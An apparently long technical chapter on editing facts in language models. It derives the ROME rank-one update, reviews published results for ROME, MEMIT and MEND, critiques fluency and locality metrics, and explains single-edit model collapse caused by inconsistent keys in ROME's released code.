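This is a least-squares problem with a constraint, and the standard method is to add the constraint to the error with a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

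Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Now subtract the equation for the old matrix and write $C$ for $KK^T$. The term $VK^T$ cancels:

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$$

$C$ is symmetric. If it also has an inverse, then

$$\hat W - W = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Only $\Lambda$ is still unknown. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and using $\hat W k_* = v_*$ shows that $v_* - Wk_* = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*$. Solving for $\Lambda$ gives the change that ROME adds to the matrix:

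$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The factor $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix currently returns. It is a column, and $(C^{-1}k_*)^T$ is a row. Their product is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. This is called a rank-one matrix, and the method is named after it. In GPT-2 XL, $W_{proj}$ has about ten million entries. The edit can change all of them, but the column and row that describe the change contain only 8,000 numbers.

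Bau and colleagues had already noted that the row depends only on the key and on $C$. The new value determines what the edit does to the keys it affects, but not which keys those are.

$C$ is the sum of $kk^T$ over the preserved keys, and it measures how much ordinary text uses each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model and using every kind of token, not just names. An editor computes $C$ once per layer and can reuse it for any number of facts. Its scale doesn't matter, since multiplying $C$ by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

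The formula doesn't depend on the assumption that $W$ is a least-squares fit, which looks doubtful because the matrix wasn't trained to be one. *CoRect* (2026) reaches the same solution by keeping the layer's new outputs as close as possible to its old ones, on average over ordinary keys, while meeting the constraint. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) similarly shows that if ordinary keys follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the ROME update stores the new pair while adding the least possible variance to the layer's output. So ROME causes the smallest average disturbance of any exact edit to that matrix, whatever the matrix stores. The size of that disturbance depends on the key and the value.

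All of this assumes that $k_*$ is the same vector everywhere in the formula. The original code uses different vectors in different places, and *The Fall of ROME* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that this inconsistency can ruin a model with one edit.

### An example in two dimensions

A small case shows where the disturbance goes. Let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Suppose ordinary text produces the key $(1, 0)$ four times and the key $(0, 1)$ once. Then

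$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The editor wants the key $k_* = (1, 1)$ to return $v_* = (1, 3)$. At present it returns $(1, 1)$, so the gap is $(0, 2)$. Dividing each entry of the key by the matching entry of $C$ gives $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\, 1)$, and the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. The change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

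The edit closes the gap exactly, since $\Delta k_* = (0, 2)$. But it also changes the outputs for the other two keys, which was not intended. The well-used key $(1, 0)$ now returns $(1, 0.4)$, a shift of 0.4. The rare key $(0, 1)$ returns $(0, 2.6)$, a shift of 1.6.

An editor without information about ordinary text could set $C$ to the identity. In the example, both keys would then shift by 1. *SALVE* (2025) uses the identity in a ROME-style baseline that suppresses one class in an image classifier.

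| | Shift for the well-used key (1, 0) | Shift for the rare key (0, 1) | Sum of squared shifts over all five ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ from ordinary text | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| $C$ set to the identity | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Using the real $C$ reduces the total by about a third, and it does so by sparing the common key at the expense of the rare one. No exact edit could bring the total below 3.2. Substituting $\Delta$ back into the sum of squared shifts gives the general minimum:

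$$\frac{\|v_* - W k_*\|^2}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

This is zero only if $v_* = Wk_*$, in which case there was nothing to edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) accurately describes the update as favouring directions that disturb stored pairs least. However, the formula only moves the damage to directions that are rarely used in the sample behind $C$. If a direction seldom occurs in Wikipedia but matters for writing computer code, for example, the formula gives little weight to damage there.

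The formula also shows what happens to any other key $k$:

$$\Delta k = s(k)\,(v_* - W k_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Every token receives the same push towards "Paris", multiplied by a number $s(k)$. This number is 1 for the edited key, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the two keys in the example. When someone rewords the question, the key at "Needle" changes slightly, and $s$ has to stay near 1 for the edit to still work. For another landmark in Seattle, $s$ has to be near 0. Generalization and locality therefore make opposite demands on $s$, and the edit is most likely to wrongly affect subjects whose keys resemble the edited one. Meng and colleagues filled CounterFact with prompts about neighbouring subjects for this reason.

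### Results in 2022

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editors on 7,500 CounterFact cases in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J. One of these editors, MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues had published the year before, is a separate network that learns in advance to turn the gradient for a correction into a weight change. Meng and colleagues tested the editor based on knowledge neurons only on GPT-2 XL.

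The table shows the percentage of prompts that passed CounterFact's tests of edit success, rewording and neighbouring subjects. All three tests compare the probabilities of the old and new objects.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: success | GPT-2 XL: rewording | GPT-2 XL: neighbours | GPT-J: success | GPT-J: rewording | GPT-J: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
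| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | – | – | – |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Almost every method could produce the new answer on the edited prompt, but only ROME also did well on both reworded prompts and neighbours. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact scored 97.0 per cent on reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL, but only 5.5 per cent on neighbours. ROME had less of an advantage on the easier zsRE test, where it succeeded on 99.8 per cent of the edits but did worse on reworded questions than editors trained on zsRE.

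The neighbour scores understate how much a ROME edit affects other subjects, because a correct object can lose probability and still be more probable than the false one. In GPT-J, the edits lowered the score on neighbour prompts by only 4.1 points, from 83.0 to 78.9 per cent, but they reduced the correct objects' average lead in probability over the false ones by more than a quarter, from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points.

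The difference between the methods is easier to see in longer text. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, then had the model continue several prompts. The unedited model wrote about radiation research with his wife, Marie. After a ROME edit, it described Curie working with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and when a prompt began "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", it credited him with the first vaccine. The edit affected even sentences that never mentioned a field of work.

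With limited fine-tuning, the answer depended on the prompt's wording. One prompt produced an answer about vaccines and another an answer about the discovery of radium. MEND was inconsistent in the same way. Its outputs placed Curie's expertise "in the field of medicine and medicine in science" but also credited him with discovering the neutron with Henri Becquerel. De Cao and colleagues' editing method produced the repeated "medicine" quoted earlier.

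They also prompted the edited models about Robert Millikan, another physicist, whom the edit should not have affected. After edits with MEND or the editor of De Cao and colleagues, the model generated text that gave his field as medicine, and after plain fine-tuning the text described him as studying the human mind. After the ROME edit, the text gave his field as astronomy, which was also wrong, but the unedited model had made the same mistake, so ROME did well by the definition of locality.

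The edit did not include the claim that Curie invented a vaccine, which shows that a successful edit can lead to more false statements than the editor put in. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model generates plausible details to go with its new fact, and that these are likely to be false. This is harmless for a counterfactual, but someone correcting a real error would face the same problem.

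Human readers agreed that the edits carried over into longer text. Fifteen volunteers compared passages written after 50 facts were inserted with ROME or with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. N-gram entropy had not detected this loss of fluency.

### How the results have held up

These results date from 2022, cover two models that are small by today's standards, and use CounterFact's lenient test, which a model can pass while still preferring some third answer. Success rates on reworded prompts are much lower in later tests of the same method. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025), ROME succeeded on 99.35 per cent of CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL but on only 46.71 per cent of reworded prompts. The unedited model scored zero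 for edit success in that comparison, against 22.2 per cent in the 2022 table, so the 2025 scoring was probably stricter. Yang and colleagues, who used a corrected version of ROME, found similar rates on reworded prompts, about 42 per cent for GPT-2 XL and 50 per cent for GPT-J.

In the 2025 comparison, fine-tuning scored 58.34 per cent on reworded prompts, higher than ROME. ROME still led on locality, with 95.91 per cent against 77.56 for fine-tuning. The claim that ROME avoids the trade-off between generalization and locality therefore seems too strong. ROME still looks like a precise way to change one answer, but the change carries over to new wordings less reliably than the original scores suggested.

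Single edits also work in a newer model, Llama 3 8B. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) repeats ROME's original set-up with 10,000 separate edits, restoring the model after each one. ROME succeeded on 99.9 per cent of the edits in Llama 3 8B, the same as in GPT-J. As a side effect, correct answers to the locality prompts lost about five percentage points of probability on average, as they did in the two older models.

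### One fact, in one direction

The formula inserts a single pair. An editor can apply it again to the edited matrix, but $C$ still describes the original sample of ordinary text and gives no special protection to facts inserted since, so a later edit can disturb an earlier one. *ALOE* (2026) tested streams of up to 1,301 edits, in which ROME lost almost all its edit success on CounterFact in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It kept more of its edit success in Qwen3-8B, but with a locality of 0.20 or less out of 1. MEMIT computes one joint change for many facts and spreads it over several layers.

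The key also explains why an edit works in only one direction. *But is it really in Rome?* describes tests, mostly on GPT-2, in which an edit had changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the model gave directions past the Colosseum. But it still completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum". That prompt doesn't contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so the edited key never occurs and the matrix doesn't return the new value.

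Edits also fail, for the same reason, when a prompt describes the subject instead of naming it. After an edit changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, the model wrote "French" whenever his name appeared in the prompt, but wrote "Spanish" for "the founder of Amazon". The post's author tried only a modest number of prompts and found that results could change with the wording, so these cases illustrate the limit but don't show how often it applies.

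One completion shows the edit taking effect partway through. Given "The famous tower in Paris is called the", the edited model answered "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." The key was absent until the model wrote the tower's name, so it first answered as it had before the edit. The name then supplied the key, which retrieved the new value, Rome.

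## How fluency and unintended damage are measured

Besides n-gram entropy and locality, some editing papers report perplexity or scores on standard tests of general ability. Each of these measures can stay almost the same while the model gets much worse in some other way.

### Repetition

N-gram entropy measures how varied the short phrases in a text are. An n-gram is a run of $n$ words. If $f(k)$ is the share of a text's n-grams that are the particular n-gram $k$, the entropy is

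$$H = -\sum_k f(k)\,\log_2 f(k)$$

Meng and colleagues calculated this for pairs and triples of words in the edited model's text and reported a weighted average of the two.

Suppose a model writes 65 words, which form 64 overlapping pairs. If all the pairs differ, each makes up 1/64 of the total and the entropy is $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, the maximum for a text of that length. If the model repeats "medicine in" throughout, only the pairs "medicine in" and "in medicine" occur, and the entropy is about 1 bit. If it repeats a single word, the entropy is zero.

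Shuffling the words of the varied passage produces nonsense, but nearly all its word pairs still differ, so the entropy stays close to 6 bits. Shuffling can raise the score of ordinary prose, because it breaks up common pairs such as "of the". The maximum score also depends on length, so scores are only comparable between texts of about the same length.

The table shows the fluency scores from the 2022 comparison of editors on CounterFact.

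| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 626.6 | 621.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 607.1 | 387.8 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 621.4 | 622.8 |
| Knowledge neurons | 570.4 | – |
| Editor of De Cao and colleagues | 586.6 | – |
| The same editor, trained on CounterFact | 383.0 | – |
| MEND | 624.2 | 620.5 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 570.0 | – |
| ROME | 621.9 | 620.1 |

The scores appear to be in hundredths of a bit. If so, text from the unedited GPT-2 XL has about 6.27 bits of entropy, as much variety as 77 equally common n-grams, and text from fine-tuned GPT-J has 3.88 bits, or about 15 equally common n-grams. The fine-tuned model scores lower because it repeats itself. After an edit that made the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, it wrote that his parents were from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt" and repeated the word for the rest of its output.

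Low scores in the table are therefore a reliable sign of damage, but high scores are harder to interpret because each is an average over thousands of edits, which a few ruined texts barely lower. De Cao and colleagues' editor averaged 586.6 even though it produced the "medicine medicine" passage about Pierre Curie. The knowledge-neuron editor's score fell by 56 points although it seldom inserted the new fact, so even a failed edit can reduce fluency.

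A newer repetition score has the same weakness, because some damaged models don't repeat themselves. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits to each of two models with EMMET, a successor to MEMIT. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the repetition score (higher is worse) rose only from 6.3 to 6.4, while the model's average on five general tests fell from 51.4 to 15.3. The tests cover common sense, factual recall, word prediction, academic subjects and programming. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average fell from 49.9 to 7.4, and the repetition score also worsened, from 11.1 to 29.3.

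### Human readers

The 15 volunteers who compared ROME with limited fine-tuning each judged ten sets of passages about an invented fact. Each set contained one passage from the unedited GPT-2 XL, one from the model after a ROME edit and one after limited fine-tuning. Three volunteers judged the set for each of the 50 facts, which gave 150 judgements of fluency.

ROME and limited fine-tuning are about equally fluent as measured by n-gram entropy, scoring 621.9 and 621.4. The readers, however, were 1.3 times less likely to rate ROME's text as the more fluent of the two. This may be because n-gram entropy detects only repetition, while the readers also looked for other flaws. Their instructions included a worked example whose least fluent passage was choppy, contradictory and repetitive, and changed topic at random.

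One published sample is incoherent in a way that entropy doesn't detect. The edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, and the ROME-edited model continued a prompt about the language people speak there. It wrote that the Chinese were coming back to Shanghai, then that this was the same as saying they were coming to Beijing, before moving on to the falling yuan. The phrases are varied and the sentences are grammatical, but the sentences don't follow from one another. All three readers preferred the text from limited fine-tuning.

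The evidence for a loss of fluency is weak. If readers had to prefer one of the two texts each time, a ratio of 1.3 means about 85 judgements against 65, a gap that chance could easily produce. Readers also disagreed a good deal. All three found ROME's text the most fluent after an edit that made the model treat the ice hockey player Marián Hossa as a baseball player, but for another sportsman each reader put a different model first. Their judgements give some reason to doubt the entropy scores, but don't establish how much a ROME edit reduces fluency.

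### Perplexity as an alarm

Human ratings are slow to collect, and running a set of standard tests after every edit takes too long when there are thousands of edits. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, proposed perplexity as a quick substitute. It measures how badly a model predicts a text that someone else has written. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is

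$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model predicts the text as well as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. Perplexity is measured on a fixed text, so unlike n-gram entropy, it doesn't depend on what the edited model writes, and a model can't score well by generating shuffled nonsense.

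Yang and colleagues collected 10,000 English sentences of uniform length from books, Wikipedia and web pages. Before editing, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 68.4 on text of this kind, GPT-J 50.3 and Llama2-7b 37.3. To test whether higher perplexity means worse results on ordinary tasks, they damaged each model to 23 different levels of perplexity. Twenty were spread as evenly as possible between the original perplexity and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000.

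The researchers used whatever edits produced the perplexity they needed. A single ROME edit raised Llama2-7b's perplexity to 9,613, while 18 successive edits by limited fine-tuning raised it only to 97. They tested every damaged model on three tasks, and Llama2-7b on three more. Performance fell as perplexity rose, with a statistically significant rank correlation on every task (p below 0.01). The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, where scores soon dropped to the level of guessing and could fall no further.

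Two edits to GPT-2 XL show how badly the usual scores can mislead. One changed the maker of the software Motion from Apple to Microsoft, and the other changed the stated location of Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto. The table's consistency score compares the vocabulary of the generated text with that of reference texts about subjects that share the new property. PIQA asks the model to choose between two ways of doing an everyday physical task, so guessing scores 0.50.

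| Measure | Motion: Apple to Microsoft | Vanderbilt: Nashville to Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | 1 | 0 |
| Consistency | 69.1 | 43.7 |
| N-gram entropy | 612 | 643 |
| Perplexity | 6,275 | 68.4 |
| PIQA accuracy | 0.55 | 0.71 |

After the Motion edit, the model had perfect locality, a high consistency score and an n-gram entropy only slightly below normal. But its PIQA accuracy was close to chance, and its perplexity was about 90 times the original. The collapse seems connected to the subject, a single common word at the start of the prompt. After the Vanderbilt edit, the model failed the locality test and had a lower consistency score, but its perplexity and PIQA accuracy did not change.

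Yang and colleagues are only partly right to take the Vanderbilt result as evidence that locality is misleading. An edit that changes a model's answer to an unrelated question has done unintended damage, even if the model still writes well and scores normally on PIQA. Locality and perplexity measure different kinds of harm, and the Motion edit shows that good locality doesn't guarantee general ability.

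Yang and colleagues treat a perplexity above 1,000 as a sign of collapse, but this threshold misses many models that are damaged but have not collapsed. In another of their experiments, they used MEMIT to make 107 ordinary CounterFact edits to Llama2-7b, one after another. Perplexity rose only from 37 to 100. Accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.28 on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing gives 0.25, and from 0.186 to 0.012 on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. PIQA accuracy fell less, from 0.78 to 0.71.

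The correlation also provides little evidence about small changes. The perplexity levels below 1,000 were about 50 points apart, so even the smallest step more than doubled Llama2-7b's perplexity. Yang and colleagues explicitly intended perplexity as a way to detect drastic changes in one model, not as a precise measure of ability.

### Damage that perplexity misses

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, found much larger damage with almost unchanged perplexity. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices of different strengths, and deleted the strongest 1 per cent of these rather than inserting facts. In the layers they chose in Llama-3.1-8B, that 1 per cent accounted for about 38 per cent of the sum of squared weights.

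The table shows the results for that model. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems, and in this MMLU test the model wrote out its reasoning. The random control changed the same matrices by a matched amount in random directions.

| Matrices changed | Points lost on GSM8K | Points lost on MMLU | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices that decide where a token attends | 25.1 | 13.8 | 0.10 |
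| MLP matrices | 17.2 | 15.6 | 0.14 |
| All attention and MLP matrices | 32.4 | 25.1 | 0.22 |
| Random control | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the share of problems the model solved fell from 57.8 to 32.7 per cent, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a tenth of a point. Changing the MLP matrices raised perplexity more but lowered the GSM8K score less, so perplexity also ranked the damage in the wrong order. The same kind of change to attention in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, lowered its average on five reasoning tests from 66.2 to 38.8.

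This is partly because perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict without careful reasoning. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 6, and an edit makes one token in a hundred ten times less likely. Perplexity then rises by a factor of $10^{0.01}$, to 6.14. But the solution to a mathematics problem may be a hundred tokens long, and one wrong number is enough to spoil it. Shihab and colleagues found errors of this sort after the deletion. The model paid less attention to the tokens that mattered for the problem, and it more often assigned a quantity to the wrong person or thing.

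Deleting the strongest directions of a matrix is a far cruder change than editing a single fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. The experiment therefore shows that perplexity can miss serious damage, but not that fact edits cause damage of this kind. Shihab and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing the strongest tenth of the directions made both perplexity and reasoning much worse, so perplexity does not miss the damage from every deletion. They warn against treating stable perplexity as proof that a model's abilities are intact, and they recommend testing the specific tasks that matter. Steady perplexity after an edit is only weak evidence that the edit was safe, though a sharp rise is good evidence of harm.

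### Locality tests

Perplexity on general text also can't show whether an edit has changed a particular unrelated answer. CounterFact's neighbour prompts test this, but only by comparing the probabilities of two answers. If an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris also makes the model place Seattle's Pike Place Market in Chicago, the model still passes as long as it assigns Seattle a higher probability than Paris.

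The neighbour prompts also never mention the edited subject, so the edited key doesn't occur in them. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced CounterFact+, a stricter version that puts text related to the edit before the unrelated prompt. For example, a sentence about the Space Needle might come before a question about Pike Place Market. According to Yang and colleagues, this can shift the edited model's response towards the new object. This is plausible for a ROME edit, because attention can copy the value that the subject's name retrieves into an answer about something else.

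CounterFact+ also measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's full next-token distributions before and after the edit, which detects shifts that a comparison of two answers misses. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that recent editing methods had low locality under the new tests, with large side effects that the older tests had not detected.

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argued that the standard scores barely measure locality. Part of their criticism is that the tests compare the edited model's answers with reference answers from the dataset, when they should compare them with the unedited model's answers. They put 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and another model judged that only 33 per cent of the replies agreed with the dataset. For the other two thirds,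 the test measures whether the edit has preserved knowledge that the model didn't have.

Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. For example, a model that replies "MIT" fails if the reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Only 0.5 per cent of Llama's correct replies matched the reference answer exactly.

A more lenient score uses teacher forcing. The evaluator feeds the model the question followed by the correct answer, and checks whether the model would have predicted each token of the answer. Even a model that can't answer the question gets credit for "Institute of Technology", because those words usually follow "Massachusetts". Llama predicted 40.6 per cent of the answer tokens for questions it had answered correctly and 37.6 per cent for the rest. Because the gap is only three points, the score is unlikely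 to show when an edit has destroyed the model's ability to answer a question.

Liu and colleagues checked this by making edits that should differ greatly in how much they disturb the model. MEMIT has a setting, $\lambda$, that determines how heavily it penalizes changes to the preserved keys' values. They inserted 2,000 zsRE facts in a single batch at each of five settings of $\lambda$. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the average shift in the preserved values grew by a factor of roughly a thousand or more in every edited layer. The table shows the resulting locality scores, which are percentages except for the divergence.

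| $\lambda$ | Exact match | Answer tokens predicted | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Most likely next token unchanged | Overlap of ten most likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.2 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.6 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 | 91.8 |
| 150,000 | 3.6 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 | 76.5 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 5.2 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 | 70.3 |
| 1,500 | 4.6 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 | 66.8 |
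| 150 | 4.8 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 | 59.7 |

At the usual setting, the edits changed the model's most likely next token for more than half of the unrelated questions, yet the two standard scores on the left rose above those of the unedited model. Taken at face value, the higher scores would mean that 2,000 edits improved the model's knowledge of facts that nobody had edited.

A change in answer format seems a more likely explanation. A chat model may begin its reply with "The actor was" where the dataset expects only a name. Two thousand edits that each insert a short, direct answer could make the model more likely to answer in the dataset's style, which would raise both standard scores. But the same change would lower the measures on the right, because a reply that starts with the name has a different first token from one that starts with "The". A drop from 100 to 43.6 therefore doesn't mean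 the model lost more than half its knowledge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they look at predictions at only one position and can miss other valid continuations.

Their comparison of editing methods is better evidence for the new measures. They ranked ten methods by locality on CounterFact and again on zsRE, then calculated Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. With the standard scores, $\tau$ averaged 0.10, so a method's rank on one dataset barely predicted its rank on the other. With the overlap measures, $\tau$ was between 0.75 and 0.97. On zsRE, AlphaEdit scored slightly better than MEMIT on the standard measures, but it left the most likely token unchanged for only 32.6 per cent of the questions, against 46.0 per cent for MEMIT. Small differences in the standard scores are therefore weak evidence that one editor preserves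 unrelated knowledge better than another.

### Giving the model the answer during the test

Teacher forcing also inflates edit success. Suppose the new answer has four tokens and the edited model gets only the first one wrong. The evaluator replaces the wrong token with the right one before the model predicts the next, so the model can still score 75 per cent. In real use the wrong token would stay, and the model would probably go on to write a different answer.

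*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual evaluation with a realistic one, in which the model must write the answer by itself. Every edit started from a fresh copy of the original model, so damage from earlier edits could not affect the results. The table shows edit success for Llama-2-7b-chat on zsRE, CounterFact and a third dataset, QAEdit. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Method | zsRE: usual | zsRE: realistic | CounterFact: usual | CounterFact: realistic | QAEdit: usual | QAEdit: realistic |
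|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| MEND | 0.967 | 0.288 | 0.997 | 0.478 | 0.942 | 0.333 |
| ROME | 0.964 | 0.741 | 0.996 | 0.836 | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| MEMIT | 0.950 | 0.685 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.929 | 0.552 |

All four methods look nearly perfect in the usual evaluation, but in the realistic one ROME fails on about a quarter of the zsRE edits and MEND on more than two thirds. FT-M scores highest on zsRE in the usual evaluation but falls well behind ROME and MEMIT when the model has to write its own answers. Success on reworded questions drops too, from 0.811 to 0.656 for ROME on zsRE and from 0.744 to 0.411 on QAEdit.

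The two evaluations differ in more than the use of teacher forcing, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop teacher forcing causes. Most methods lose less on CounterFact than on the other datasets. This is consistent with teacher forcing causing much of the drop, because many of CounterFact's answers are short names, which leave fewer tokens for the evaluator to supply.

Park and colleagues let the edited model continue a prompt freely for up to 50 tokens, and count the edit as successful only if the new object appears and the old one doesn't. This catches models that give the new answer and then return to the old one, which a comparison of probabilities would miss. They also put a sentence before the prompt, since people rarely ask about a fact without any context. For instance, after an edit that changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, an earlier question about the iPhone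 can lead the model to say "Apple" again.

With 1,000 MEMIT edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 90.9 per cent succeeded without a preceding sentence. Success fell to 72.7 per cent when a preceding sentence contained a word related to the old object, and to 46.4 per cent when it named the old object itself. Some of this drop may come from the test, because after a sentence about basketball, the word "basketball" is more likely to appear in the next 50 tokens even if the model has already given the new answer. In another test of MEMIT on the same model, Park and colleagues checked only the first ten tokens, and 86.5 per cent of the edits succeeded after sentences with words related to the old object.

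## Why a single edit can make a model incoherent

A small number of edits ruin a model in one step. One of them, which changed the maker of Motion to Microsoft, left GPT-2 XL with near-chance test scores. Yang and colleagues came across the problem when they used ROME to add a single fact to GPT-J, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model wrote meaningless text, and its scores on three standard tests fell almost to chance. The fact was true and simple, so the damage probably came from how ROME wrote it into the weights.

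### Rare, but easy to provoke

The researchers measured how often this happens by running ROME on each of CounterFact's 21,919 records, starting from the original model each time, and counting any perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. GPT-2 XL collapsed after 77 of these edits, GPT-J after 85 and Llama2-7b after 21. GPT-J had the highest rate, at fewer than one edit in 250. The zsRE edits caused no collapses.

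When a model did collapse, the damage was almost total. In the edited GPT-J model with the highest perplexity, accuracy on PIQA fell from 0.75 to 0.52, where guessing scores 0.50. Accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on Hellaswag, which asks for the most sensible of four endings to a passage, and from 0.61 to zero on LAMBADA, which asks for a passage's last word. The worst edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7b caused similar damage.

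Even if all 85 collapsed GPT-J models had repeated a single word over and over, the average fluency score over the whole dataset would have dropped by only about 2.4 points out of 620.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the records that caused a collapse had a single common word as their subject, placed at the start of the prompt, as in "Scotland's capital city is" or "Xbox is a product of". The two models also collapsed on almost the same facts. Judging by the counts, all but one of the 77 records that made GPT-2 XL collapse also made GPT-J collapse.

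Yang and colleagues then tested whether they could provoke the failure. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 new false facts with one-word subjects at the start of the prompt, such as "France is famous for the Pyramids". When they used ROME to insert each fact separately into GPT-2 XL, 469 of the edits made the model collapse. That is about a third, nearly a hundred times the rate in CounterFact. The pattern therefore predicts the failure well, though two thirds of the new facts did not cause it. One reason may be that a single word can consist of several tokens.

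### One formula, two keys

Yang and colleagues compared a collapsed Llama2-7b with a healthy edited one and found that the weights in the edited layer had changed far more in the collapsed model. The formula for a ROME edit doesn't obviously explain this difference. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) looked for a cause in ROME's objective and found none. They then checked the released code and discovered that it doesn't compute the formula in the ROME paper. Yang's group independently found the same discrepancy and reported it in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the final version of *The Fall of ROME*.

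The paper's formula uses the prefix-averaged key $k_*$ throughout. The code uses it in some places, but in others it uses the subject's key from the edit prompt alone, with no prefix in front. If $k_u$ stands for this bare key, the code computes

$$\Delta_{code} = \frac{(v_* - W k_u)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_u}$$

The bare key replaces the average in the gap between the new and old values, and once more at the end of the denominator.

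In the correct formula, the denominator $k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$ is a kind of squared length, so it is positive for any key except zero and small only if the key itself is small. The code's denominator instead measures how closely two different vectors, the bare key and the average, agree. The result is close to correct when they are similar, but if they point in unrelated directions, the denominator can be almost zero, and dividing by it makes the change to the weights enormous.

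Yang and colleagues measured the denominator for the edits that caused a collapse and for 1,000 ordinary CounterFact edits. They also repeated the failed edits after replacing every bare key with the averaged one, a correction they call C-ROME (Consistent-ROME).

| Model | Denominator, ordinary edits | Denominator, collapse cases | Perplexity before editing | Perplexity after ROME, collapse cases | Perplexity after C-ROME, collapse cases |
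|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama2-7b | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

In GPT-2 XL, the denominator was 240 times smaller in the collapse cases than in ordinary ones. The numerator was only about twice as large, and in Llama2-7b it was actually smaller, so the denominator accounts for the huge changes. The results for C-ROME confirm this, since it alters nothing except the keys and perplexity stays near its original level. (The paper calls the perplexities in the table maxima, but its appendix lists a value of about 179,000 for GPT-2 XL, so the worst collapses went further than the table suggests.)

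### The mismatch in two dimensions

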